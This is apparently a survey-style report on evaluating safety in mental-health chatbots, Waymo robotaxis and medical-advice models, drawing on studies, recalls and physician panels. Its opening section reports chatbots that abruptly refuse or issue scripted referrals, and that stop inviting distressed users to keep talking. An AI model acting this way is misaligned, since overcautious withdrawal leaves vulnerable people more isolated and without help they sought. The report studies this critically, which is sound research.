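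*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a sudden refusal or scripted referral can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person more isolated. Its evidence is mainly users' own descriptions, which cannot show how often such responses lead to harm.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured a less obvious form of withdrawal. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one at a time. They then assessed 829 responses from the open model OLMo-2-32b.

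The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14% of responses. For a client who mentioned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard, because research with patients suggests that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They tested only one model, so the figures may not apply to commercial chatbots.

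A second check can reduce unnecessary interruptions. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a design in which a fast classifier flags possible risks, then a slower reasoning step looks for harmless explanations, such as a figure of speech or a past event with no sign of current danger. If the risk seems real, the system gives the chatbot instructions for that type of crisis, so it can guide the person to help without abruptly ending the conversation. As with Anthropic's review of conversations about nuclear weapons, the second step cannot catch anything the first one missed.

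### Where psychiatrists disagree

Clinicians do not all agree on which interruptions are necessary and which are harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute practice session. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses and 0 if none does. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

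Responses about suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed. Individual ratings differed from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave consistent reasons for their ratings. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Another worried that a safe response could be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot often has no information about, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

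The third psychiatrist therefore gave 92% of responses a 2 for how well they explained the chatbot's limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third almost always gave a 2. Their average, 3, reflects neither view. Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise without resolving the disagreement, so a developer has to choose a policy and explain it.

Clinicians agree much more when the questions are more specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they rated particular tasks, such as whether the chatbot had confirmed that the user was at risk and guided them towards human care, and their agreement was about 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judd and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of ratings and found kappas from 0.64, for whether a response named the danger, to 0.82, for whether it gave a specific source of help. Developers can therefore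 check fairly reliably whether a chatbot follows a written policy, even if clinicians dispute the policy itself.

One disputed question is what a chatbot should do when a user refuses help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports a test of 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each of the 2,550 scripted conversations opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The simulated user then declined every referral, up to ten times, and changed the subject. All the chatbots recommended outside help, but the number of refusals before they stopped varied widely, and newer versions stopped sooner.

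A psychiatrist who puts safety first might see this as a dangerous decline, while one who cares most about keeping the person talking might prefer a chatbot that stops repeating the referral. The test used scripted users, so it could not show which approach would lead more people to accept help.

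## Software fixes and human confirmation in robotaxis

Psychiatrists disagree about what a chatbot should do when someone refuses help, but traffic law is clear about school buses. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's driverless taxis broke this rule repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, even after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities.

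### Limiting where the car drives

The simplest way to protect a car from a rare situation is to keep the car out of it. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as particular streets, speeds, times of day and weather. Waymo describes its cars as "level 4" under SAE J3016, the standard that defines automated driving terms. A level 4 system does all the driving within its ODD, and if something goes wrong it has to bring the car to a safe stop without a driver's help.

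Companies can often narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which their cars are allowed to drive, much faster than they can repair the software. In May 2026 Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about a defect that might cause its cars to slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall.

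An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the system can tell when the car is about to leave it. A map shows which streets are allowed, but a storm can start or a road crew can close a lane during a trip.

### Turning hazards into test scenarios

Engineers also use scenario-based testing, in which they list the dangerous situations that can arise inside the ODD and test the car in each. They might start with a description such as "a school bus is stopped on the other side of an undivided road", turn it into ranges, such as a distance of 10 to 80 metres, and pick exact values for each test. With eight variables and five values for each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 versions of this one scene.

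A simulator can run many test scenarios, and engineers repeat a smaller selection with real cars. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo begins with closed-course trials, then moves to phased testing on public roads.

Several standards cover this work. ISO 34503 sets out how to specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive, and ISO 34502 sets out how to evaluate safety with scenarios. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the software misreads a scene. Developers following it must look for unknown dangerous situations as well as known ones. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. These standards let developers choose much of what they test, so developers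 need advice from people who know how school buses, roadworks and traffic police operate.

### The school-bus defect

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

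The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules in Waymo's software: stop for school buses, and avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The second rule did no harm until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

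A scenario test can miss a fault like this if it ends too early. The cars did stop or slow down for the bus, so a test that ended then would have passed the faulty software. The test has to continue until the bus pulls in its stop arm. Engineers also have to repeat it with every new release, because an update to one part of the software can break behaviour that used to be correct.

Ordinary road testing would probably have taken a long time to reveal the problem. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, test drivers would need to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. The true distance may be shorter because not every incident led to a citation. In simulation, however, an engineer can put a school bus in every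 trip.

On October 30 Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and by November 17 it had updated all the affected cars. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. In early December Waymo announced a recall, the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect, and on December 10 it filed the recall report, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no further work because the cars already had the update.

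Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But Austin's school district listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo had told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. More violations followed in 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* describes one on March 25, when a car passed a bus while children were boarding.

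On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company completed the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

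Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but NHTSA could demand a new or wider recall after its review.

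### Why counting incidents is not enough

The fix may have made a difference even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17, 2025, while almost 51 weeks passed between that date and the query. Schools were closed for part of that time, but Waymo's fleet was also growing. To find out whether the failure rate fell, investigators need to know how many times the cars encountered a bus with its stop signals on.

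NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so the following figures are invented. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, and that the cars encountered 10,000 stopped buses before the fix. The failure rate was then 20 per 10,000 buses. The rate after the fix depends entirely on the number of later encounters:

| Buses encountered after the fix | Incidents per 10,000 buses after the fix | Change in the failure rate |
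|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5 | down 75% |
| 15,000 | 20 | none |
| 10,000 | 30 | up 50% |

In every row, 60% of the incidents came after the fix. Reporting may also have changed, since school officials had more reason to check their bus cameras once the Atlanta incident was in the news. More checking would produce more recorded violations even if the cars drove as before.

Waymo's reply has the same weakness. A car can pass a stopped bus without receiving a citation, and few school buses run in summer. Even if Waymo's cars had encountered 3,000 stopped buses since March and passed none, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Waymo could settle much of the question by counting encounters in its driving logs, using the same definition before and after the fix, and letting NHTSA check the count.

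However, the later incidents matter even if the rate fell, because each one may reveal a different fault.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later incidents began shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, when a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way correctly stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so.

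The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published this account in March in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

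Waymo's November update could not have prevented this incident, because it corrected a different fault. The incident also shows how hard it is to compare the cars with human drivers, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the preliminary report does not explain the agent's answer. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months. The agent may have had a poor view, too little time or too little training, and each would need a different remedy.

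Whatever the reason, a single answer from a person may be too weak to justify moving a car that has already stopped. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that it has detected a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests:

| Real situation | Requests | Agent answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Active school bus | 900 | 18 |
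| No active school bus | 100 | 98 |

The agents would answer "No" 116 times and be wrong 18 times, or 16%. At that error rate, the car should move only if passing an active school bus is less than about five times as bad as waiting needlessly, a ratio few parents would accept.

If the car needed a "No" from two agents, the chance that the bus was active would fall to about 0.4%. This assumes that the agents err independently, but two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. Alternatively, Waymo could keep the car stopped for as long as its sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the agent answers. That would prevent a mistaken agent from overriding a correct detection, but a car that mistook another object for a stop arm could be stuck for a long time.

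### The San Francisco blackout

A second opinion also doubles the work for the remote staff, who can already be overwhelmed. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

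Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. They worked during smaller outages but failed when a large fleet encountered the same problem at once.

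### Why the queue collapsed

Most of the time, one car's request has nothing to do with another's. Suppose a fleet of 600 cars sends an average of two requests a minute, and an agent takes one minute to answer each. A team of six can then handle three times the average load. If the requests are independent, the probability of receiving k of them in a given minute is:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

The chance of more than six is 0.45%, or about one minute in 220, and the team can usually clear the excess in about another minute.

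Then the power fails. Suppose each moving car now reaches a dark signal every 15 minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four of them. That adds ten requests a minute, for a total of 12, but the team can still answer only six. A queue builds up. It grows more slowly as more cars get stuck, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After t minutes, the number of cars waiting is:

waiting = 300 × (1 − e^(−t/50))

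| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 54 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 135 | 23 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 210 | 35 minutes |
| Several hours | almost 300 | almost 50 minutes |

The queue stops growing only when half the fleet is standing still, because the other 300 cars then send six requests a minute, which is as many as the team can answer.

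A manager would get almost no warning of this from yearly averages. The fleet normally sends about a million requests a year, and a five-hour outage would add at most 3,000, or 0.3%.

The company could more than double the team, but most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could also reduce the number of requests. If the software knew about the outage and asked at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in four, the total would fall from 12 requests a minute to four, which six people can handle. Waymo chose this kind of remedy, saying it was giving its cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". But people then check fewer of the crossings, so the software has to be good enough without them.

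Another option is to let one agent confirm the outage for every car in the area, since their requests are similar. But a single wrong answer could then affect hundreds of cars.

### What a car does while it waits

The delay would have mattered less if the cars had waited somewhere safe. The collision-avoidance system for drones can switch to its stored table at any moment, but a robotaxi in a junction has no equally safe alternative. It must either block traffic while it waits or move, which it may do without the confirmation it requested.

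In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this affects how the cars should be classified. He says a car qualifies as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits for help, but is arguably only level 3 if it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He wants SAE J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop.

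Smith also points out that the order in which staff answer requests matters. In images from the blackout, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately and handles requests in order of arrival could spend time on cars that are still blocked.

A worse outage could also have cut off wireless communication, and then more agents would not have helped. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars that block the road. They want local officials involved because these officials often know the most about such emergencies but have little power over the companies.

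### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some passed ramp-closure signs, and others drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus defect, in which a rule that was useful elsewhere overrode a more important one.

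Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began resuming freeway service on June 25, and by June 29 all its driverless cars had the new software.

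The problem returned in the autumn. The table combines the recall report with later figures from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Reported incidents |
|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 |
| April 19 | 5 |
| May 18 | 7 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 |
| November 9 | 3 |

Fifteen of these 24 incidents happened on three days. Unlike human drivers, robotaxis run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next may do the same. The 24 incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the overall failure rate than 24 independent ones would be. As a guardrail, Waymo could direct the rest of the fleet away from a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closed lane there.

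The 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn are not enough to determine whether the June remedy reduced the failure rate, which depends on how many closures the cars encountered. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, did not need that rate to decide that the risk was too high. On November 11 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California.

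On November 19, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The recall appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. While it develops a remedy, Waymo is relying on a narrower operational design domain (ODD), as it did with floods. The restriction prevents this failure completely, but passengers lose freeway service.

### Police officers who direct traffic

In another incident behind the DMV's decision, a Waymo car tried to pass a patrol car that was running a traffic break. During a traffic break, police slow all the vehicles on a freeway to make room for work ahead. The patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights on, and drivers are supposed to stay behind it.

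In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he slowed down because a police car was swerving in front of him. A highway patrol officer would be much less likely to leave traffic breaks out of a list of scenarios than an engineer who had never seen one, who might omit them.

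On November 19 Waymo also filed a recall concerning officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A short test could give false reassurance here too. A car may recognise a raised hand perfectly and still fail if it treats the instruction as cancelled once a truck hides the officer. Test scenarios therefore need to cover both the signal and what happens after it. Hogan raises further cases, such as a person who is not a police officer waving the car through a red light. The car then has to judge whether that person has the authority to give the instruction.

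### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, the available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure Rivers repeated in November 2026.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study by Waymo researchers, compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

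These results come from the company itself, though it took its crash data from reports that US regulators require. The data end in January 2025, before the school-bus defect appeared and before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and at two million miles a week it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. With so few deaths expected, even a large difference between Waymo's death rate and the US average could be due to chance.

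The low crash rate is consistent with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents it linked to the 2025 defect or in the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so none of them would raise its crash rate. A fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses more often than they do. To compare robotaxis with human drivers on school buses, researchers would need to count each group's violations per stopped bus. Cameras already fitted to some buses could supply part of the data.

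## Physician panels and the automated judges that stand in for them

Deciding whether medical advice is dangerous takes judgement, so researchers usually ask a panel of physicians. But physicians are slow and expensive, and companies keep releasing new models, so researchers also use automated judges, which are models that grade answers in the physicians' place.

### A scoring key for 100 cases

For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked physicians to rate possible actions instead of finished answers, so the same ratings can be used to score any model, including one released later. Their test, NOHARM, covers 100 cases in ten specialties, and the panel had 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists.

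The cases began as questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 and altered inessential details to protect the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, often adding missing details or acceptable alternatives. A case entered the test only if all its reviewers approved it. Unlike most exam questions, these cases keep some of the distracting details and information gaps of real practice.

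To list what a doctor might do, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations, then merged 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. For a simple urinary infection, a good action might be a urine test and a bad one an opioid for the pain. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Judgement | Error | Possible harm |
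|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | should be done | leaving it out | severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | uncertain | none | none |
| 3, 2 or 1 | should not be done | recommending it | mild, moderate or severe |

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

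The score covers only recommendations that match a listed action, so a model that proposed an unlisted but dangerous treatment would not lose marks.

### Agreement beyond chance

For 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. The physicians agreed closely about what to do in these cases, but a 7 means mild harm and a 9 means severe harm. The researchers therefore counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. This rule makes the "severe" label hard to dispute, but it downgrades some severe errors. If each physician independently recognised a severe error 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

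Unlike kappa, the 95.5% includes agreement by chance. Suppose two physicians each sort the same 100 pieces of advice:

| | Second physician: harmful | Second physician: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First physician: harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85. If they had applied their labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did, both would have said "harmful" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the advice and "harmless" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and:

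kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Other statistics define chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1 uses the average share of advice called harmful, here 22.5%, and puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or 35%. The AC1 for the same table is 0.77. Dhiman, Dutta and Thacker report a similar gap in a study of chatbots' answers about children's eye conditions, where one set of expert ratings had a kappa of 0.59 and an AC1 of 0.87. Readers can't compare agreement between two studies without knowing which statistic each one used.

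### Mostly errors of omission

The main NOHARM results cover 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Some of these probably reflect the scoring, since the grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omitted actions were also counselling or follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. Even so, a guardrail that checks only for harmful statements would miss most of the severe errors, as it would in the consultation summaries that Asgari and colleagues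 studied.

Each case also has ten variants with specialist-approved changes that should not affect the advice, making 1,100 tasks in total. But a model that did badly on one version of a case tended to do badly on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The 1,100 tasks therefore provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases, according to the correction that Kaur uses for families of prompts.

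The researchers then tried having a model review its own answer, revise another model's answer, or merge several answers into one. These methods did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. Overall scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own, probably because different models make partly different mistakes.

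Having a doctor write the final plan does not guarantee that it includes every appropriate action. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still did worse than leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. With all of its suggestions added, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

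### From a potential harm to an injured patient

Flawed advice injures a patient only if a doctor follows it as if it were complete and the error matters for that patient. A severe-harm rate of 10% in this test therefore does not mean that one patient in ten would be injured.

Suppose a model leaves out an essential action in 100 of 1,000 consultations, and the doctor thinks of it anyway in 80 of those 100. In the other 20, the omission harms two patients. These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on the hospital, the doctor and the illness.

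The rates may also not apply to routine visits or to patients in hospital, because the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist but mostly not urgent. Wu and colleagues caution against treating them as rates of real events. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same cases.

### When experts divide

A reference label is hardest to set when competent specialists disagree, as physicians did over an asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test. Suppose a patient may have a blood clot in the leg and cannot have a scan until morning. Six of ten specialists would start a blood thinner tonight, but the other four would wait, and a model also advises waiting.

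| Method | Reference label | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | start tonight | wrong |
| Range of acceptable answers | either | right |
| Discussion | whatever the ten settle on | depends on the discussion |
| Reporting the disagreement | six to four | agrees with 40% of specialists |

A majority vote works well if the minority overlooked something. If both views are reasonable, the vote penalises a model for giving advice that four in ten specialists would give. Accepting a range of answers avoids this, but the test no longer distinguishes between the two answers, and a panel that accepts wide ranges will find few errors.

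Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also let the most senior or confident person prevail and hide how divided the experts were. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), pairs of clinicians discussed any scores more than one point apart on a five-point scale. The researchers kept no record of how scores changed during discussion. They also dropped the 18 cases in which a pair could not agree, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

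Reporting the disagreement preserves the most information. But a guardrail must either act or not, so someone still has to choose a policy, as with the psychiatrists' ratings of crisis responses.

NOHARM's unanimity rule suits a public comparison of models, because one physician's judgment is not enough to count a model's answer as a severe error. The rule would suit a guardrail less well. If one of three specialists thinks some advice could kill the patient, that is a good reason to escalate the case, even if the other two disagree.

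A patient's later outcome can settle some disputes. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for another study in Rwanda, has panels of three doctors judge from only a transcript of the consultation whether a patient needed a referral. They also judge the decision using information collected 5 or 14 days later. The later information can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but a patient may also recover despite bad advice.

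### Guideline authors as the reference

Another way to handle disagreement is to give some experts more authority than others. *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (Giuffrè, You and colleagues, 2025) does this for bleeding in the upper digestive tract, which kills up to 11% of patients. Its reference answers came from lead or senior clinical guideline authors. EVAL uses expert judgement to rank models and grade individual answers.

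To rank 27 versions of nine models, the researchers measured how closely each version's answers resembled the experts' answers. The simplest method compared the words they used. The best one, a fine-tuned version of a program called ColBERT, compared the words' meanings in context. They then checked each ranking against people's grades, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated:

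| Questions | Shared words | Fine-tuned ColBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 written by experts | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 117 asked by trainee doctors | 0.28 | 0.81 |

ColBERT can therefore separate good models from poor ones cheaply, but it is less reliable at distinguishing among the best ones. The best version, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, scored 0.699 for similarity and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.683, a difference that was not statistically significant. But human graders accepted 88.5% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the experts' questions and only 73.1% of o1's.

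For individual answers, the team trained a grader on responses that people had already marked. Its marks matched theirs on 87.9% of answers from a version of GPT-4 that could look up reference text. That average includes answers generated at very high temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Above 1.6, only 12% of the answers were correct, so most were easy to reject. Below 1.2, the grader recognised 90% of correct answers but only 67% of wrong ones, so a hospital using it as a guardrail would have let through a third of the wrong answers.

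On the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the grader made the opposite kind of error. Rejecting answers that scored below 1.2 caught 89% of the wrong ones but also excluded 27% of the correct ones. A grader may therefore need a different threshold for each model.

The researchers also had each model write five answers and kept the one the grader scored highest. This raised accuracy by 8% to 9% of its original value across all temperatures, but by only about 1% at temperatures below 1.2.

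EVAL also depends on experts having settled the main questions. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may fall outside the guidelines, and then even the experts who wrote them may disagree.

### Cheap and consistent judges in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested automated judges on questions from Rwandan community health workers, which five language models and local clinicians had answered in English and Kinyarwanda. Six doctors from a district hospital had scored answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions. The earlier study that collected these scores, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, describes the doctors as senior, but four of the six had three years' experience. Unlike EVAL's guideline authors, the doctors were chosen to represent everyday practice in Rwanda.

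Five language models scored the same answers. A model counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | harsher than the doctors on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | more lenient on 8 |
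| GPT-OSS | 0 | mixed |

(The paper's discussion reports only one match for GPT-5.) Combining judges into a jury raised the best result to five criteria. The researchers had fit that jury's weights to the same doctors' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A jury with equal weights matched on only one criterion.

Even the most expensive automated judge cost only about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a doctor. The judges were also consistent, with an average kappa of 0.90 when the same judge scored the answers again. But they agreed with doctors much less than they agreed with one another. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, compared with 0.53 between two different judges.

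The automated judges did worst at detecting demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of sex or ethnicity. Almost all of them gave every answer a perfect score on this measure, while the local doctors saw possible bias in some answers. Combining the judges into a jury could not correct the mistake because they all made it.

Models that judge bias may be biased themselves. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a test in which researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and checked whether a model's predictions stayed the same. Across 16 models, the average score for consistency by race was 0.11, and none scored above 0.5. Comparing matched cases also detects bias better than asking a judge to spot it, because a single answer may look reasonable until someone sees what the matched patient was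 told.

Automated judges do better with narrower questions. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench judges check whether an answer meets specific conditions written for each case, such as naming the right dose, while the judges in the Rwandan study gave general scores. The Rwandan team also used a simple prompt and models from 2025, so newer judges given local guidelines might do better.

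In NOHARM, too, physicians decide how harmful each action or omission is, and a language model judge only checks which of the listed actions an answer contains. On 1,410 of these checks, the model's average kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. These kappas give partial credit for near misses, such as "partly covered" instead of "fully covered".

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes that a jury of models also rate the harm, so that physicians don't have to. The Rwandan results are a good reason to check such a jury against local physicians first.

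Judging answers by something easier to check than harm can also mislead. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested advice about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, cited sources the most reliably of the five systems, with a perfect score for citation accuracy, but it also accounted for five of the nine severe safety problems recorded. Nine problems are too few to rank the systems firmly on safety, but a program that checked only citations would have ranked OpenEvidence first.

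### Dangerous advice in a few clusters

Even a good judge can assess only the answers it receives, which matters in a test of parents' questions about children's vision problems and ADHD. Both conditions can make a child seem inattentive, so a chatbot may mistake one for the other. It may also agree when a parent proposes changing the child's medicine.

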